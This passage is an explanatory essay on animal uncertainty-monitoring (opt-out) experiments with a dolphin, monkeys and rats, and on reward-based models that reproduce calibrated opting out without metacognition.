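# Animal uncertainty-monitoring experiments and associative explanations of calibrated behavior

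## What is an opt-out experiment, and what did the first ones find?

In research on uncertainty monitoring, comparative psychologists, who study behavior and mind across species, ask whether an animal can detect that it is likely to be wrong and whether it acts on what it detects. People often do both, as when they check an answer they doubt, put off a decision or ask for help. Psychologists call this capacity metacognition, the monitoring of one's own cognitive states or processes and the use of the result to guide behavior. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, recount that the psychologist John Flavell introduced the term, and that for some time researchers thought the capacity was mostly or even uniquely human.

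Animals cannot say that they are unsure, so an opt-out experiment gives them a behavior that can stand in for the report. The animal works through many trials, some easy and some hard, of a task with right and wrong answers. Besides the levers or icons for its answers, it has one more that lets it decline the trial. Declining is called the opt-out response. Much of the literature calls it the uncertainty response, a name that favors one interpretation. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) reason that an animal able to monitor its own cognition should recognize the trials on which it risks an error and decline those in particular.

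Researchers have tried versions of this test on apes, capuchin monkeys, macaques, pigeons, rats and one dolphin. Several of these animals decline mainly the trials they would get wrong. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about what happens inside an animal when it declines those trials.

### The dolphin and the 2,100 Hz tone

In the first of these experiments, published in 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues gave a listening task to Natua, a bottlenosed dolphin at the Dolphin Research Center in Florida. On half the trials he heard a tone of exactly 2,100 Hz, and the correct response was the High paddle. On the other half he heard a tone between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz, and the correct response was the Low paddle. Correct answers earned fish, while errors mostly brought a timeout, during which he could earn nothing.

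The dolphin could opt out of a trial by touching a third paddle. This cancelled the trial without a fish or a timeout and moved him on to another that the experimenters had chosen to be easy for him.

Only one frequency, 2,100 Hz, counted as High, and everything below it counted as Low. A 1,200 Hz tone was easy to classify because it is nearly ten semitones below the High tone, but a 2,099 Hz tone sounds practically the same as the High tone. By varying the pitch of the Low tones, the experimenters could find the dolphin's threshold, the region where he could no longer tell Low from High. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, put it at about 2,080 Hz.

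Natua answered Low to most of the clearly low tones. He answered High to the 2,100 Hz tone and also, mistakenly, to the hardest Low tones. His opt-outs clustered around the threshold, where he could no longer reliably tell the Low tones from the High one, and peaked at about 2,085 Hz. That is about 14 or 15 Hz below the High tone, or roughly an eighth of the smallest step on a piano (a semitone). So he was not skipping trials at random or out of boredom.

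The dolphin also behaved differently on hard trials, though nobody had trained him to. When the tone was easy, he swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. When it was hard, he slowed down, wavered, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Smith's group asked observers to rate these behaviors without telling them the tone's pitch, so that their expectations would not bias the ratings. The group then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many ratings that rise and fall together. They found one strong general dimension, which they described as hesitation and wavering. Natua's scores on it changed with pitch along the same curve as his opt-outs.

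In their 2009 review Smith and colleagues connected this to the work of Edward Tolman, who in the 1920s had watched rats look and run back and forth at a point of choice. Tolman thought such behavior might give behaviorists a definition of consciousness. The observation carries less weight than that, at least for the question of metacognition. Hesitation is good evidence that hard tones put the dolphin into a different condition from easy ones. But an animal pulled equally toward two paddles would also dither between them, whether or not it had any grasp of its own doubt. (The hesitation might even have served him as a cue for opting out.)

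People who took the same listening test opted out sparingly, on the hardest tones near their own threshold, and the dolphin's results looked nearly identical to theirs. According to Science News' *Unsure Minds*, a magazine article on this line of research, the human listeners also reported a good deal of uncertainty before opting out. Much of the case for animal metacognition began with the argument that, because the curves matched and the humans were monitoring their uncertainty, the dolphin probably was too. That inference is weak because two subjects can produce the same curve by different means, and only the humans could describe their uncertainty in words.

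### The sparse-dense task

Most of the later work used macaques, with a visual task in place of the tones. Macaques working for small food rewards can do about ten times as many trials in a day as a dolphin that eats whole herring. The visual task dates from 1997, when Smith, Shields and colleagues published *The uncertain response in humans and animals*. They gave human and animal observers two answers to a visual question and a way to escape from some trials into easier ones.

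In the sparse-dense task, the subject sees a box of randomly placed lit pixels on a computer screen and judges whether it contains few or many. In the version Bruce Bower described for Science News, two rhesus monkeys used a joystick to move a cursor. The correct response was to move it to the box when the box held about 3,000 lit pixels, and to a letter S when it held fewer. A correct answer earned a food pellet, and a mistake led to a wait of about 20 seconds before the next box. The monkeys could also opt out by moving the cursor to a star at the bottom of the screen, which earned no pellet but avoided the risk of the wait and started the next trial at once.

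The monkeys had no trouble with boxes that had far fewer than 3,000 dots. They looked at the screen longer and seemed uneasy when a box had about 2,600 dots or more, and they usually chose the star when it had between 2,600 and 3,000. Eight human volunteers, who played for money instead of pellets, also opted out mostly on boxes with slightly fewer than 3,000 dots.

Later versions split the densities evenly between the two answers. In one that Smith and colleagues described in 2019, the box has one of 60 densities, each 1.8 percent denser than the one before, so the densest box has a little under three times as many lit pixels as the sparsest. Levels 1 to 30 count as sparse and levels 31 to 60 as dense. Trials are hardest around levels 30 and 31, which require different answers but differ by less than two percent in lit pixels.

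The consequences of opting out also varied between studies, which matters because each consequence gives the animal a different reason to like the opt-out response for its own sake. In the dolphin experiment, opting out led to an easy trial and so very probably to a fish. In some later experiments, it led only to the next trial, drawn at random. In others, it earned food directly, but less food, or less desirable food, than a correct answer.

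### The shape of the results

Researchers usually plot the results of such an experiment as three curves, one for each response. The horizontal axis shows the stimulus, from the lowest tone to the highest or from the sparsest box to the densest. The vertical axis shows the percentage of trials on which the subject made each response, so the three curves add up to 100 percent at every point.

One answer dominates at the left end and the other at the right, and each becomes less common toward the middle. The two curves cross at the breakpoint, the stimulus level at which the subject switches from one answer to the other. The breakpoint can differ from the boundary the experimenters set. Natua's breakpoint was about 2,080 Hz, but the correct boundary was just under 2,100 Hz, so he tended to call the hardest Low tones High.

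The opt-out curve is low at both ends and rises to a hump near the breakpoint. A subject that pressed the third lever at random would produce a flat line, and one that disliked the task or liked the lever would produce a higher flat line. The hump means that something available to the subject on each trial, and related to how hard that trial is, controls the choice to opt out, and the dispute is about what that something is.

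### Terms for what the dolphin did

Behavior is calibrated when it tracks the subject's chance of being right, for example when the subject declines more often where its accuracy is lower. Natua's opt-outs were calibrated in that he rarely declined tones far below the High tone, which he would have classified correctly, and declined most often on tones where his answers were close to guesses.

An experiment can fail to find calibration. Wendy Shields, one of Smith's coauthors, trained two monkeys to remember pairs of shapes. A monkey then saw one shape of a pair and, before the test, moved a cursor to that shape to indicate that it could remember the partner, or to a star to indicate that it could not. The test followed either way. According to Science News, the monkeys were about equally accurate after either choice, and Shields concluded that choosing the star could not count as evidence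 that they had thought about what they knew.

A second way to measure calibration is to compare accuracy on trials the subject chose to take with accuracy on trials it had to take. Higher accuracy on the chosen trials is called the chosen-forced advantage, or "accuracy divergence" in Crystal (2019). The reasoning, which Crystal traces to Robert Hampton's 2001 work on memory in monkeys, is that an animal that can tell whether it has a memory should score better if it can decline the test whenever the memory is gone.

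Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the dolphin's tones are easy and he gets 95 percent of them right, while the other half are hard and he gets 55 percent of those right. Without the third paddle, he would score 75 percent overall. With it, suppose he declines none of the easy tones and 60 percent of the hard ones. Of every 100 trials, he then answers 50 easy ones and 20 hard ones, and gets about 58 or 59 of those 70 right. His score rises to about 84 percent, a chosen-forced advantage of nearly nine points. If he declined trials at random, the advantage would be zero.

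The example also shows a limit of the measure. The dolphin gains his nine points by avoiding hard tones, and he would gain them whether he was monitoring his own confidence or had learned to dislike sounds near 2,085 Hz.

The behavior might depend on first-order or second-order mental states. A first-order state is about the world, such as the dolphin's impression that a tone is rather high. If the dolphin also registers that this impression is unreliable, he has a second-order state, which is a state about one's own mental state.

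A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. A dolphin that is 70 percent confident that the tone was High has a credence of 0.7 in that proposition. In the middle of the threshold region, the dolphin's credence, if he has one, would be close to 0.5. Even a middling credence is a first-order state, because the proposition is about a sound, not about the dolphin's mind.

To be metacognitive under the definition given earlier, Natua would also have to monitor how well he was listening and touch the third paddle because of what he noticed.

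An associative explanation attributes the behavior to links between stimuli, responses and past rewards, without any such monitoring. Smith and colleagues sketched one for their own dolphin in 2009. On their account, tones near the threshold had mostly led to timeouts, so both ordinary paddles became slightly aversive when those tones sounded. The third paddle had led to easy trials and no timeouts, so over many repetitions he learned to touch it when he heard such a tone. His opt-outs would then be learned avoidance, like avoiding a food that has made one ill. Explanations of this kind rely on response strength, which is how strongly past rewards incline the animal to make a given response to a given stimulus. Several researchers have since built mathematical models in which reward history alone produces the hump in the opt-out curve.

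### What the two sides disagree about

Researchers in this debate agree that the dolphin opted out near 2,085 Hz and that the monkeys chose the star for boxes just short of 3,000 dots, but they disagree about the process that produced those choices.

Smith, Shields and Washburn (2004) concluded in their survey article, *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition*, that low-level accounts tied to stimuli could not explain the results. They credited the animals with a higher-level decision process that sets criteria for responding through controlled (roughly, deliberate and effortful) cognition. They described the performances as functional parallels to conscious human thought, but left open whether any feeling of knowing or not knowing accompanied them.

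The journal printed 21 commentaries alongside the article, and Science News sorted the opinions into three groups. Some commentators agreed that certain animals think consciously about uncertain situations. Others held that an animal without an obvious best response may walk away, as it would from bad-tasting food, and that human observers then interpret this as doubt. A third group doubted that any experiment could settle the question for animals without language.

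The skeptics could appeal to Morgan's Canon, the principle that an animal's behavior should be explained at the lowest psychological level that can account for it. Comparative psychologists have followed it since the early twentieth century, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that an animal has metacognition. It is fair to ask why the principle should apply so strictly here, when nobody applies it to a human who produces the same curve. The usual answer is that humans, unlike dolphins, have given other evidence of metacognition, above all by talking about it.

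Opinion has shifted since. In 2009 several contributors to a special journal issue still held that familiar learning principles could explain most or all of the findings. A decade later Smith and colleagues wrote that the associative debate had "largely evaporated". They are a party to that debate, but Subias and colleagues, in an independent review, also report a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain what nonhuman primates do. That consensus rests on later experiments with better controls, so it does not settle what Natua was doing in 1995.

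### Three claims that often travel together

"The dolphin was uncertain" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the animal's behavior tracks its accuracy. This claim concerns only the record of trials, so one could check it by plotting opt-outs against errors, without any opinion about the animal's mind. The early experiments established it for the dolphin and the monkeys.

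Calibrated behavior does not entail the bolder claim that the animal has graded credences. On that claim, the dolphin's belief that he is hearing the High tone weakens by degrees as the tone drops from 2,100 Hz toward 1,200 Hz. This would explain the behavior naturally, because he would answer when his credence is near one or near zero and decline when it is in between. But if reward history has given the third paddle the greatest response strength for tones near the threshold, he will decline the same trials whether or not he has beliefs.

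The boldest claim is that the animal represents its own uncertainty. On this view, the dolphin has some state about his own mind, besides his beliefs about the tone, and that state leads him to the third paddle. This would make him metacognitive, but graded credences do not entail it either. Someone who thinks rain is about as likely as not may take an umbrella while thinking only about the weather. A dolphin might in the same way treat a tone as a poor bet and leave it alone. Subias and colleagues report that Peter Carruthers, a philosopher and a leading skeptic, has proposed a similar explanation with a coauthor, in which the animals appraise the risk in front of them and need no awareness of being uncertain.

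The psychologist Josef Perner, whom the same review cites, distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. An animal can be uncertain, and behave sensibly because it is, without knowing that it is uncertain. Flavell made a similar distinction in his remarks to Science News. He suggested that animals and human infants may have conscious feelings of uncertainty, but that only human adults think about those feelings.

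The reverse implications don't hold either. An animal could have finely graded credences that matched its real accuracy poorly, and then its behavior would not be calibrated. An animal might also have a crude second-order signal, an all-or-nothing sense of not knowing, without finely graded beliefs about the world. So each claim needs its own evidence.

The stronger the meaning given to "represents", the more evidence the boldest claim requires. Subias and colleagues distinguish two current conceptions of metacognition. Declarative metacognition involves concepts of mental states, so the animal would have to think, in some form, that it does not know. Procedural metacognition involves only feelings, such as uncertainty or confidence, which guide behavior without any concept of knowledge. No one has inferred declarative metacognition from an opt-out curve, and few would try. Procedural metacognition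 is a more plausible candidate, but critics question whether it should count as "meta", since an anxious feeling set off by a hard tone might be just another reaction to the tone. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to classify these processes, and more data from dolphins would not resolve it.

### Why the first design could not decide

The dolphin experiment showed that Natua's behavior tracked his accuracy. Its design could not show more than that, because the tones that were hard for him were also the ones that had led to timeouts.

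At 1,200 Hz, the dolphin got a fish almost every time he touched Low. Touching the third paddle instead brought an easy trial and probably the same fish a little later, so he gained nothing by opting out. At 2,085 Hz, answering was close to a coin toss between a fish and a timeout, while the third paddle still led to an easy trial and a probable fish, so opting out was the better choice. An animal that monitored its uncertainty would answer at 1,200 Hz and opt out at 2,085 Hz. An animal with no such monitoring would do the same if it had learned, over many trials, which paddle worked out best for which sounds. Both explanations therefore predict the same peak in opt-outs at the same frequencies.

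In their 2009 review, Smith and colleagues themselves used the dolphin study to illustrate the problem. They named two features that allow an associative explanation. The sounds near threshold formed a recognizable class that caused errors, so they might have acted as cues. The feedback after each trial was also clear, so the dolphin could connect each sound and each paddle with what followed. Smith and colleagues also worried about experiments that reward opting out with food, because the animal then has a reason to opt out that is unrelated to difficulty. The dolphin got no fish for opting out, but the easy trial that followed may have been a milder reward.

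Ten years later, Smith and colleagues defended the original study more firmly. They argued that an associative explanation needs a stimulus to which the opt-out response can attach, and that there was none at 2,085 Hz. That tone differed from the High tone by a small fraction of a semitone, and tones came about a minute apart, with the trainer's signals and the feeding routine sounding in between. Smith and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that any known animal could hold a separate category for such a small difference under those conditions. In their view, the dolphin at threshold was failing to assign the sound to either of the two kinds he knew, rather than hearing a third kind.

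This is a good argument against the simple view that Natua learned "Low", "High" and "in between" as he might have learned three colors, but it is weaker against a subtler associative explanation. That explanation requires only that the 2,085 Hz tone produce, on average, a different inner impression from the tones that were safe to answer, even if he could not recognize the tone itself. The tone evidently did, because he opted out more at 2,085 Hz than at 2,100 Hz. If he could associate such middling impressions with past timeouts, learning from reward could still explain his behavior. Natua may have responded to a middling impression of pitch or to the unreliability of his impression, and the 1995 data fit both possibilities because the same tones produced both.

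## How could reward history alone produce the same pattern?

Opting out gave Natua an easy trial, and nobody can say how much that was worth to him. The suggestion that he had learned which paddle worked out best therefore remains imprecise. A 2007 experiment on rats set an exact value in food pellets for every response. Two years later, three skeptics used those values to build a mathematical model of an animal that learns from reward without monitoring its own uncertainty.

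### Rats, noises and pellets

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted for rats a memory test that Robert Hampton had designed for monkeys. A rat heard a burst of white noise and had to judge whether it was short or long, with the boundary at 4 seconds. Foote's doctoral dissertation, *Play It Again* (2010), describes eight durations, each about 22 percent longer than the one before. The short noises ran from 2 to 3.62 seconds and the long ones from 4.42 to 8. Noises near the boundary were the hardest to classify.

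Before the levers appeared, the rat had to decide whether to take the test. After the noise, lights came on in two small openings in the wall. If the rat poked its nose into one of them, two levers came out, one correct for short noises and the other for long. If it chose the other opening, it declined the test. On a third of the trials, only the opening that led to the test lit up, so the rat had to take the test.

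The correct lever earned six pellets and the wrong lever none. Declining earned three pellets, whatever the noise had been. (Foote's dissertation says one pellet in its text but three in its diagram of the procedure, and Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, also gives three.)

The rats declined more often as the noise came closer to 4 seconds. Their accuracy also fell toward that boundary, and it fell further on forced trials than on trials they had chosen to take. At the time, researchers accepted these two results together as the mark of metacognition. *Metacognition in animals*, a 2009 review by Crystal and Foote, traces the accuracy requirement to Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth, who worked with pigeons. Inman and Shettleworth had argued in 1999 that an animal without metacognition would score the same whether or not it could decline, so the rats met their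 requirement.

The evidence was more limited than the averages suggest, because it came from only three of the eight rats. A critical blog post with the same title as the original paper, *Metacognition in the Rat*, quotes Foote and Crystal's account of the other five. Those rats took the test on about 98 percent of the trials they could have declined, and the experimenters thought they had never learned what the openings did. The post also estimates from the published charts that the remaining three rats declined roughly 0, 40 and 20 percent of trials with the easiest noises, and 15, 70 and 45 percent with the hardest. All three declined hard noises more often than easy ones, but their rates differed widely.

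According to the post, the rats got just under half of the hardest noises right on forced trials and about 75 percent right when they could decline, even if they seldom declined. Declining cannot produce so large a gain in a rat that declines 15 percent of the time. If it would get 50 of 100 hard noises right, and all 15 that it declines would have been errors, it still gets only 50 of the other 85 right, or 59 percent. The chart's points for these rats may come from only a few trials. If the gap is real, something besides declining raised the rats' accuracy, and neither metacognition nor reward history explains it.

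### A model animal that monitors nothing

In their 2009 article *Metacognition in animals*, which shares its main title with Crystal and Foote's review, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti called their account the behavioral economic model. They had first developed it to explain how animals judge intervals of time, and they applied it to the rats because the reward for each response in that experiment was stated. The model assumes that an animal's impressions of a stimulus are noisy, and that the animal makes whichever response has the highest expected payoff given its impression.

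Suppose a noise lasts *t* seconds. The rat forms an inner impression of its length, *x*, but the same noise does not produce the same impression every time. In the model, *x* follows a bell curve centered on the natural logarithm of *t*, with a standard deviation σ that is the same for all durations:

*x* ~ Normal(ln *t*, σ)

The logarithm incorporates Weber's law, under which perceptual errors grow in proportion to the size of the thing judged. So a rat should confuse 6 seconds with 8 about as readily as 3 with 4.

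The rat has access only to *x*, not to *t*. If a noise seems to have lasted a little over 4 seconds, it may have been one of the long noises, or it may have been the 3.62-second noise on a trial when it happened to seem longer. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it was long:

P(long | *x*) = P(long) × P(*x* | long) / P(*x*)

Here P(long) is the share of noises that are long, P(*x* | long) is how often long noises produce the impression *x*, and P(*x*) is how often that impression occurs across all noises. P(long | *x*) is close to one when the noise seems to have lasted 8 seconds, and one half when it seems to have lasted exactly 4 seconds.

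The expected payoff of a response, written Q, is the chance that it is correct times the reward for being correct. Opting out pays the same amount after every impression:

Q(long lever) = P(long | *x*) × 6

Q(short lever) = P(short | *x*) × 6

Q(opt out) = 3

The rat does not have to know Bayes' theorem. Q(long lever) is the average number of pellets that the long lever earns after impressions like *x*, and an animal could learn such an average by trial and error. (Whether an animal whose choices follow P(long | *x*) has a credence is a separate question.)

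Finally, the animal always makes the response with the highest Q. Jozefowiez and colleagues stress that this rule is deterministic and that the model does not include uncertainty, because each impression leads to exactly one response. The smooth curves of a real experiment come from variability in perception. A 4.42-second noise seems long on one trial and middling on another, so it leads to different responses. The model animal's rate of opting out at a given duration *t* is the share of the bell curve around ln *t* that lies over the impressions for which opting out has the highest Q.

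The animal in this model uses an impression of the noise and a record of what each response has earned. The impression is a first-order state, and the animal never assesses how good it is.

### Why would any rat take three pellets?

If the model animal values rewards only by the number of pellets, it never opts out. There are only two answers, so the better one has a probability *p* of at least 0.5 of being right. Choosing it earns 6*p* pellets on average, which is more than the three from opting out unless *p* is exactly 0.5, when the two are equal.

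*Metacognition in the Rat* raises this point as an objection to the experiment, and suggests that the five rats that almost never declined had found the policy that earned the most food. But the same arithmetic applies to a rat with perfect metacognition. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) illustrate this with a quiz show in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, a short reply to their critics. The host asks which of two football clubs won a European title and offers $1,000 for the right answer, with no penalty for a wrong one. A contestant who knows she has no idea should still guess, because saying "don't know" earns nothing. Knowing that one doesn't know is a reason to decline only if declining is rewarded. So both explanations of the rats' behavior need a further reason why a rat would take the three pellets.

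For Jozefowiez and colleagues, that reason is risk aversion. Given a choice between two units of food for certain and an even chance of one or three, many animals take the certain two, although the average is the same. The usual explanation is that each extra unit of food is worth less to the animal than the one before. The model therefore replaces the amount of reward, *A*, with its subjective value, *A* raised to the power *c*. An animal is neutral about risk when *c* = 1, avoids it when *c* is below 1, and seeks it when *c* is above 1.

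In the rat experiment, answering is now worth *p* × 6^*c* and opting out is worth 3^*c*. The animal opts out when

*p* × 6^*c* < 3^*c*, that is, when *p* < 0.5^*c*

At *c* = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and *p* is never below that. The best fit to the rats was *c* = 0.46, which gives a threshold of 0.5^0.46, or about 0.73. An animal with that value opts out whenever its better answer has less than a 73 percent chance of being right, because six pellets are worth only about 1.4 times as much to it as three.

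The weak point of the risk-aversion explanation is that the modelers did not measure the rats' attitude to risk separately. They chose the value of *c*, 0.46, that best reproduced how often the rats declined. *Metacognition in the Rat* also quotes Foote and Crystal's paper as reporting evidence that rats are "risk prone" in a similar situation, which would mean a *c* above 1 and no opt-outs. The post adds that luck evens out over many trials, so a rat has little risk to avoid. That argument is less persuasive because, according to Foote, the trials were about eight minutes apart, a long wait after earning nothing. The experimenters could have tested the risk-aversion explanation directly by offering the same rats a choice between three guaranteed pellets and a 50% chance of six. This might also have shown whether the five rats that rarely declined were less averse to risk than the other three.

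### A worked example

Suppose the noises produce three equally common impressions. The better answer is right 95 percent of the time after a clear impression, 80 percent after a fair one, and 55 percent after a poor one. With *c* = 0.46, six pellets have a subjective value of about 2.28 and three pellets about 1.66.

| Impression | Better answer is right | Value of answering | Value of opting out | Choice |
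|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 2.17 | 1.66 | answer |
| Fair | 80% | 1.82 | 1.66 | answer |
| Poor | 55% | 1.25 | 1.66 | opt out |

When the animal has to answer every time, its accuracy is the average of 95, 80 and 55 percent, or about 77 percent. When it can opt out, it answers only after clear and fair impressions, and its accuracy rises to 87.5 percent. It declines the hard trials and shows a chosen-forced advantage of nearly 11 points, so it meets both of the usual criteria for metacognition.

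Opting out after poor impressions also slightly lowers the model animal's average earnings, from the 4.6 pellets a trial it would get by answering everything to 4.5. Like a person who buys insurance, it accepts a lower average return in exchange for less risk.

Noisy perception can make an animal without metacognition more accurate when it has the chance to decline, contrary to what Inman and Shettleworth expected. If a rat heard every 4.42-second noise as the same length, learning to avoid that length would make it decline good and bad trials alike. But its perception varies. On some trials the noise seems clearly long, and the rat answers correctly. On others it seems to last 4 seconds, and the rat declines a test on which it would have been close to guessing. Its accuracy on the trials it takes therefore rises, although the stimulus has not changed.

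### The fit to the rats, and the misfit

Jozefowiez and colleagues fitted the model to the rats' averages in two steps. They first chose σ to match accuracy on forced trials, where *c* has no effect, and got 0.38. Then they chose *c* to match how often the rats declined. They did not adjust either parameter to match accuracy on chosen trials, so the model's accuracy on those trials is a prediction.

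The equations can be worked through with these two values, taking the eight durations as equally common. The model rat then opts out whenever a noise seems to have lasted between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds, with these results:

| Noise (seconds) | Opts out | Correct when forced | Correct when it chose the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.62 or 4.42 | 47% | 60% | 66% |
| 2.97 or 5.38 | 37% | 78% | 88% |
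| 2.44 or 6.56 | 23% | 90% | 97% |
| 2 or 8 | 11% | 97% | 99% |

The opt-out column matches the rats' average fairly well, though the rats declined the easiest noises more often than the model does. The accuracy columns fit worse, because the model predicts higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced ones at every duration, and the rats showed this advantage only at the hardest. Jozefowiez and colleagues remark that the model shows rather better "metacognition" than the rats did.

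They call the misfit irrelevant to their main point. They are right if that point is that an animal without metacognition can meet the two criteria, since one working example shows this even if it does not resemble a rat. But the misfit matters to the further claim that the rats chose in this way. At the easiest durations it could be an accident, since accuracy near 97 percent leaves little room for an advantage. Accident is a less plausible explanation for the second-hardest noises, where the model predicts an advantage of about ten points. Still, the model was fitted to the average of three rats that behaved very differently, and no single *c* can describe them all. The misfit does not favor metacognition either, because a rat that monitored its own accuracy should also have gained something on moderately hard noises.

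In their review, Crystal and Foote agreed that a close relative of this model, the response-strength model that Smith and colleagues published in 2008, applied to their own rat data. Foote then trained eight new rats on a design in which they could hear a noise again before judging it. On hard noises, the rats were more accurate after a repeat they had to hear than after one they had chosen, and Foote took this in her dissertation as evidence of metacognition. But the abstract of the published version, quoted in *Metacognition in the Rat*, reports a mixed pattern and concludes that the results "call into question" earlier findings of metacognition in rats.

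The model by Jozefowiez and colleagues shows that meeting the two criteria is not sufficient evidence of metacognition, but it leaves open whether some animals that meet them have it. Their conclusion that Occam's razor "almost compels" the view that animals lack metacognition is therefore stronger than the model supports.

### Extending the model to memory

The rats in this experiment had just heard the noise they were judging. In a memory test, the stimulus may have ended long before the animal responds, so one might expect an explanation based on impressions of stimuli to fail. In the usual memory test, the animal sees a sample, waits, and then chooses between two responses, one of which is correct for that sample. Hampton's monkeys and Shettleworth's pigeons both opted out more often after longer waits.

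Jozefowiez and colleagues borrowed from the psychologists White and Wixted the idea that forgetting is a kind of blurring. The impression of the sample does not disappear during the wait. Its bell curve widens:

σ = *d*₀ + *kD*

where *D* is the length of the wait, *d*₀ is the spread when there is no wait, and *k* sets how fast the impression blurs. Judging a memory then works exactly like judging a noise, with more error.

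Their first attempt failed. As the wait grew, the model animal opted out more often and then less often, whereas Hampton's monkeys kept opting out more. The rise and fall occurs because the model opts out only when the impression lands in a fixed region between the impressions typical of the two samples. Few impressions stray that far after a short wait, and more do after a longer one. But once the bell curve is very wide, many impressions land beyond that region, and the animal answers as though it had seen the other sample. Training the model on all the waits did not help, and sometimes made the problem worse.

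The modelers then let the simulated animal account for how long it had waited, so it could learn different expected rewards for the same impression after 10 seconds and after 60. An impression that almost guarantees a correct choice after 10 seconds is unreliable after 60, so opting out earns the most reward over a wider range of impressions as the wait grows. With this change, the model opted out more often as the wait lengthened and was more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones. To keep the simulation simple, Jozefowiez and colleagues assumed that the animal measured time without error, which they admit is unrealistic.

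An animal that uses the length of the wait as a cue behaves more like a metacognitive animal, because the wait indicates how reliable its memory is. But the wait is an external cue, so an animal that has earned little reward after long waits can learn to be cautious after them without inspecting its memory.

The repair could also explain why pigeons opt out more after long waits yet are no more accurate on the trials they choose to take, a pattern that one of Hampton's two monkeys also showed. If an animal goes by the length of the wait alone, it treats all 60-second trials alike, declining those it would get right as readily as those it would get wrong. It can gain an advantage at a given wait only if its impression of the sample also influences the choice. Jozefowiez and colleagues propose that for pigeons the wait is so salient that it outweighs the impression. They find this more satisfying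 than saying that pigeons lack metacognition, which does not explain why pigeons decline more after long waits. That is fair, but a defender of metacognition could also say that pigeons judge by the wait while some monkeys check their memory. The model can fit both animals that show an advantage and animals that don't, but it didn't predict which would show one.

One objection is that Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the full range of waits, which seems too few to learn a separate set of payoffs for each. The modelers reply that the monkeys had already trained extensively with two waits and could have generalized from those. They add that the monkey with no accuracy advantage must have been relying on the length of the wait, so 100 trials were evidently enough for that cue to control its choices. This shows that such learning is possible in the time available, but not that the other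 monkey, whose accuracy did improve, learned in the same way.

### Does opting out bring the next reward sooner?

The rats earned pellets by declining, but in some experiments with monkeys, opting out earned nothing, so a model that counts only food gives that response a value of zero. In one of these, a 2006 study by Michael Beran and his colleagues, two rhesus monkeys judged whether a screen held more or fewer circles than a number the experimenters had set. A correct answer earned a pellet, an error brought a 20-second timeout, and opting out only started the next trial. The monkeys still opted out, mostly on the hardest numbers.

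Crystal and Foote suggest that opting out in such a task is rewarding because it can save time. A monkey that opts out avoids the risk of a timeout, so it may reach its next pellet sooner. They simulated Beran's task, allowing two seconds for each response and one second between trials, and varied the strength of the simulated animal's tendency to opt out. Food per minute was highest at an intermediate strength. An animal could therefore learn from its rate of feeding how readily to opt out, even though opting out never produced food.

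In their own 2009 review, Smith and colleagues replied that opting out does not speed up reward in general. An animal that opted out on every trial would never eat, and one that opted out of an easy trial would delay an almost certain pellet by several seconds. Opting out saves time only if the animal already reserves it for hard trials. They argue that this requires some way to monitor difficulty or the risk of error, so the explanation from delay still requires the ability it was meant to replace.

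The three impressions from the earlier example show how much depends on selectivity. Suppose each trial takes three seconds, each error adds 20 seconds, and each correct answer earns one pellet.

| Policy | Pellets per minute |
|---|---|
| Never opt out | 6.0 |
| Opt out only after poor impressions | 7.5 |
| Opt out of a random third of trials | 5.0 |
| Opt out only after clear impressions | 3.7 |
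| Always opt out | 0 |

Opting out after poor impressions raises the feeding rate by a quarter, but opting out at random lowers it. So Smith and colleagues are right that saving time cannot by itself explain why animals opt out on hard trials.

An animal can opt out selectively without monitoring its own uncertainty, so selectivity alone doesn't establish monitoring. In Crystal and Foote's simulation, the tendency to opt out is equally strong for every number of circles. It prevails near the boundary because the tendencies to answer "more" and "fewer" are both weak there. The feeding rate changes only the strength of the tendency to opt out, while the animal's impression of the number determines the strength of the other two. In the behavioral economic model, the animal similarly opts out after impressions for which neither answer has earned much reward.

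Smith and colleagues also object that describing an animal as maximizing its rewards is "often functionally correct, but psychologically empty", because it doesn't explain how the animal does this. The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Jozefowiez and colleagues reply that some reward must motivate any opt-out, whether or not the animal uses metacognition, and that the important question is what information the animal uses to choose.

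## Can fitting a model show which explanation is right?

One way to find out what information an animal uses is to write each explanation as a set of equations and see which fits the animal's choices better. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, fitted an associative model and a metacognitive model to the choices of one rhesus macaque, Murph. Both models fitted well, but the researchers then found that they were almost the same model under different names.

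The result mattered because such fits had become influential. Smith and colleagues report that journal editors and reviewers had required associative models in articles on animal metacognition, and had recommended rejecting articles because such a model fitted the data. One distinguished colleague described seeing the fits as a conversion experience that led to rejecting the possibility of animal metacognition. Smith had helped start the practice he was criticizing, since his group published the associative model in 2008.

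### Two models of one monkey

Murph completed about 3,000 trials of the 60-level sparse-dense task, whose boundary lies between levels 30 and 31. Each answer immediately brought food or a timeout, and opting out earned nothing. For each level, the researchers calculated how often Murph answered sparse, answered dense or opted out, which gave 180 proportions to fit. As usual, opt-outs were most frequent around the boundary.

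Both models start from a noisy impression, as the behavioral economic model does, but they differ in what the monkey does with it.

In the response-strength model, the monkey becomes reluctant to give an answer in proportion to how often it has been wrong after similar impressions. The strength of the better answer decays exponentially with its error rate:

strength of answering = exp(−*s* × *e*)

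Here *e* is the percentage of errors after impressions like the present one, and *s*, the sensitivity, sets how steeply errors weaken the answer. At the value that best fit Murph's data, *s* = 0.101, an answer that is never wrong has a strength of 1, one that is wrong 10 percent of the time has a strength of about 0.36, and one that is wrong half the time has a strength of less than 0.01. Opting out always has the same consequence, so its strength, *h*, is the same at every density, with a best-fitting value of 0.108. On each trial the model monkey makes whichever response is strongest.

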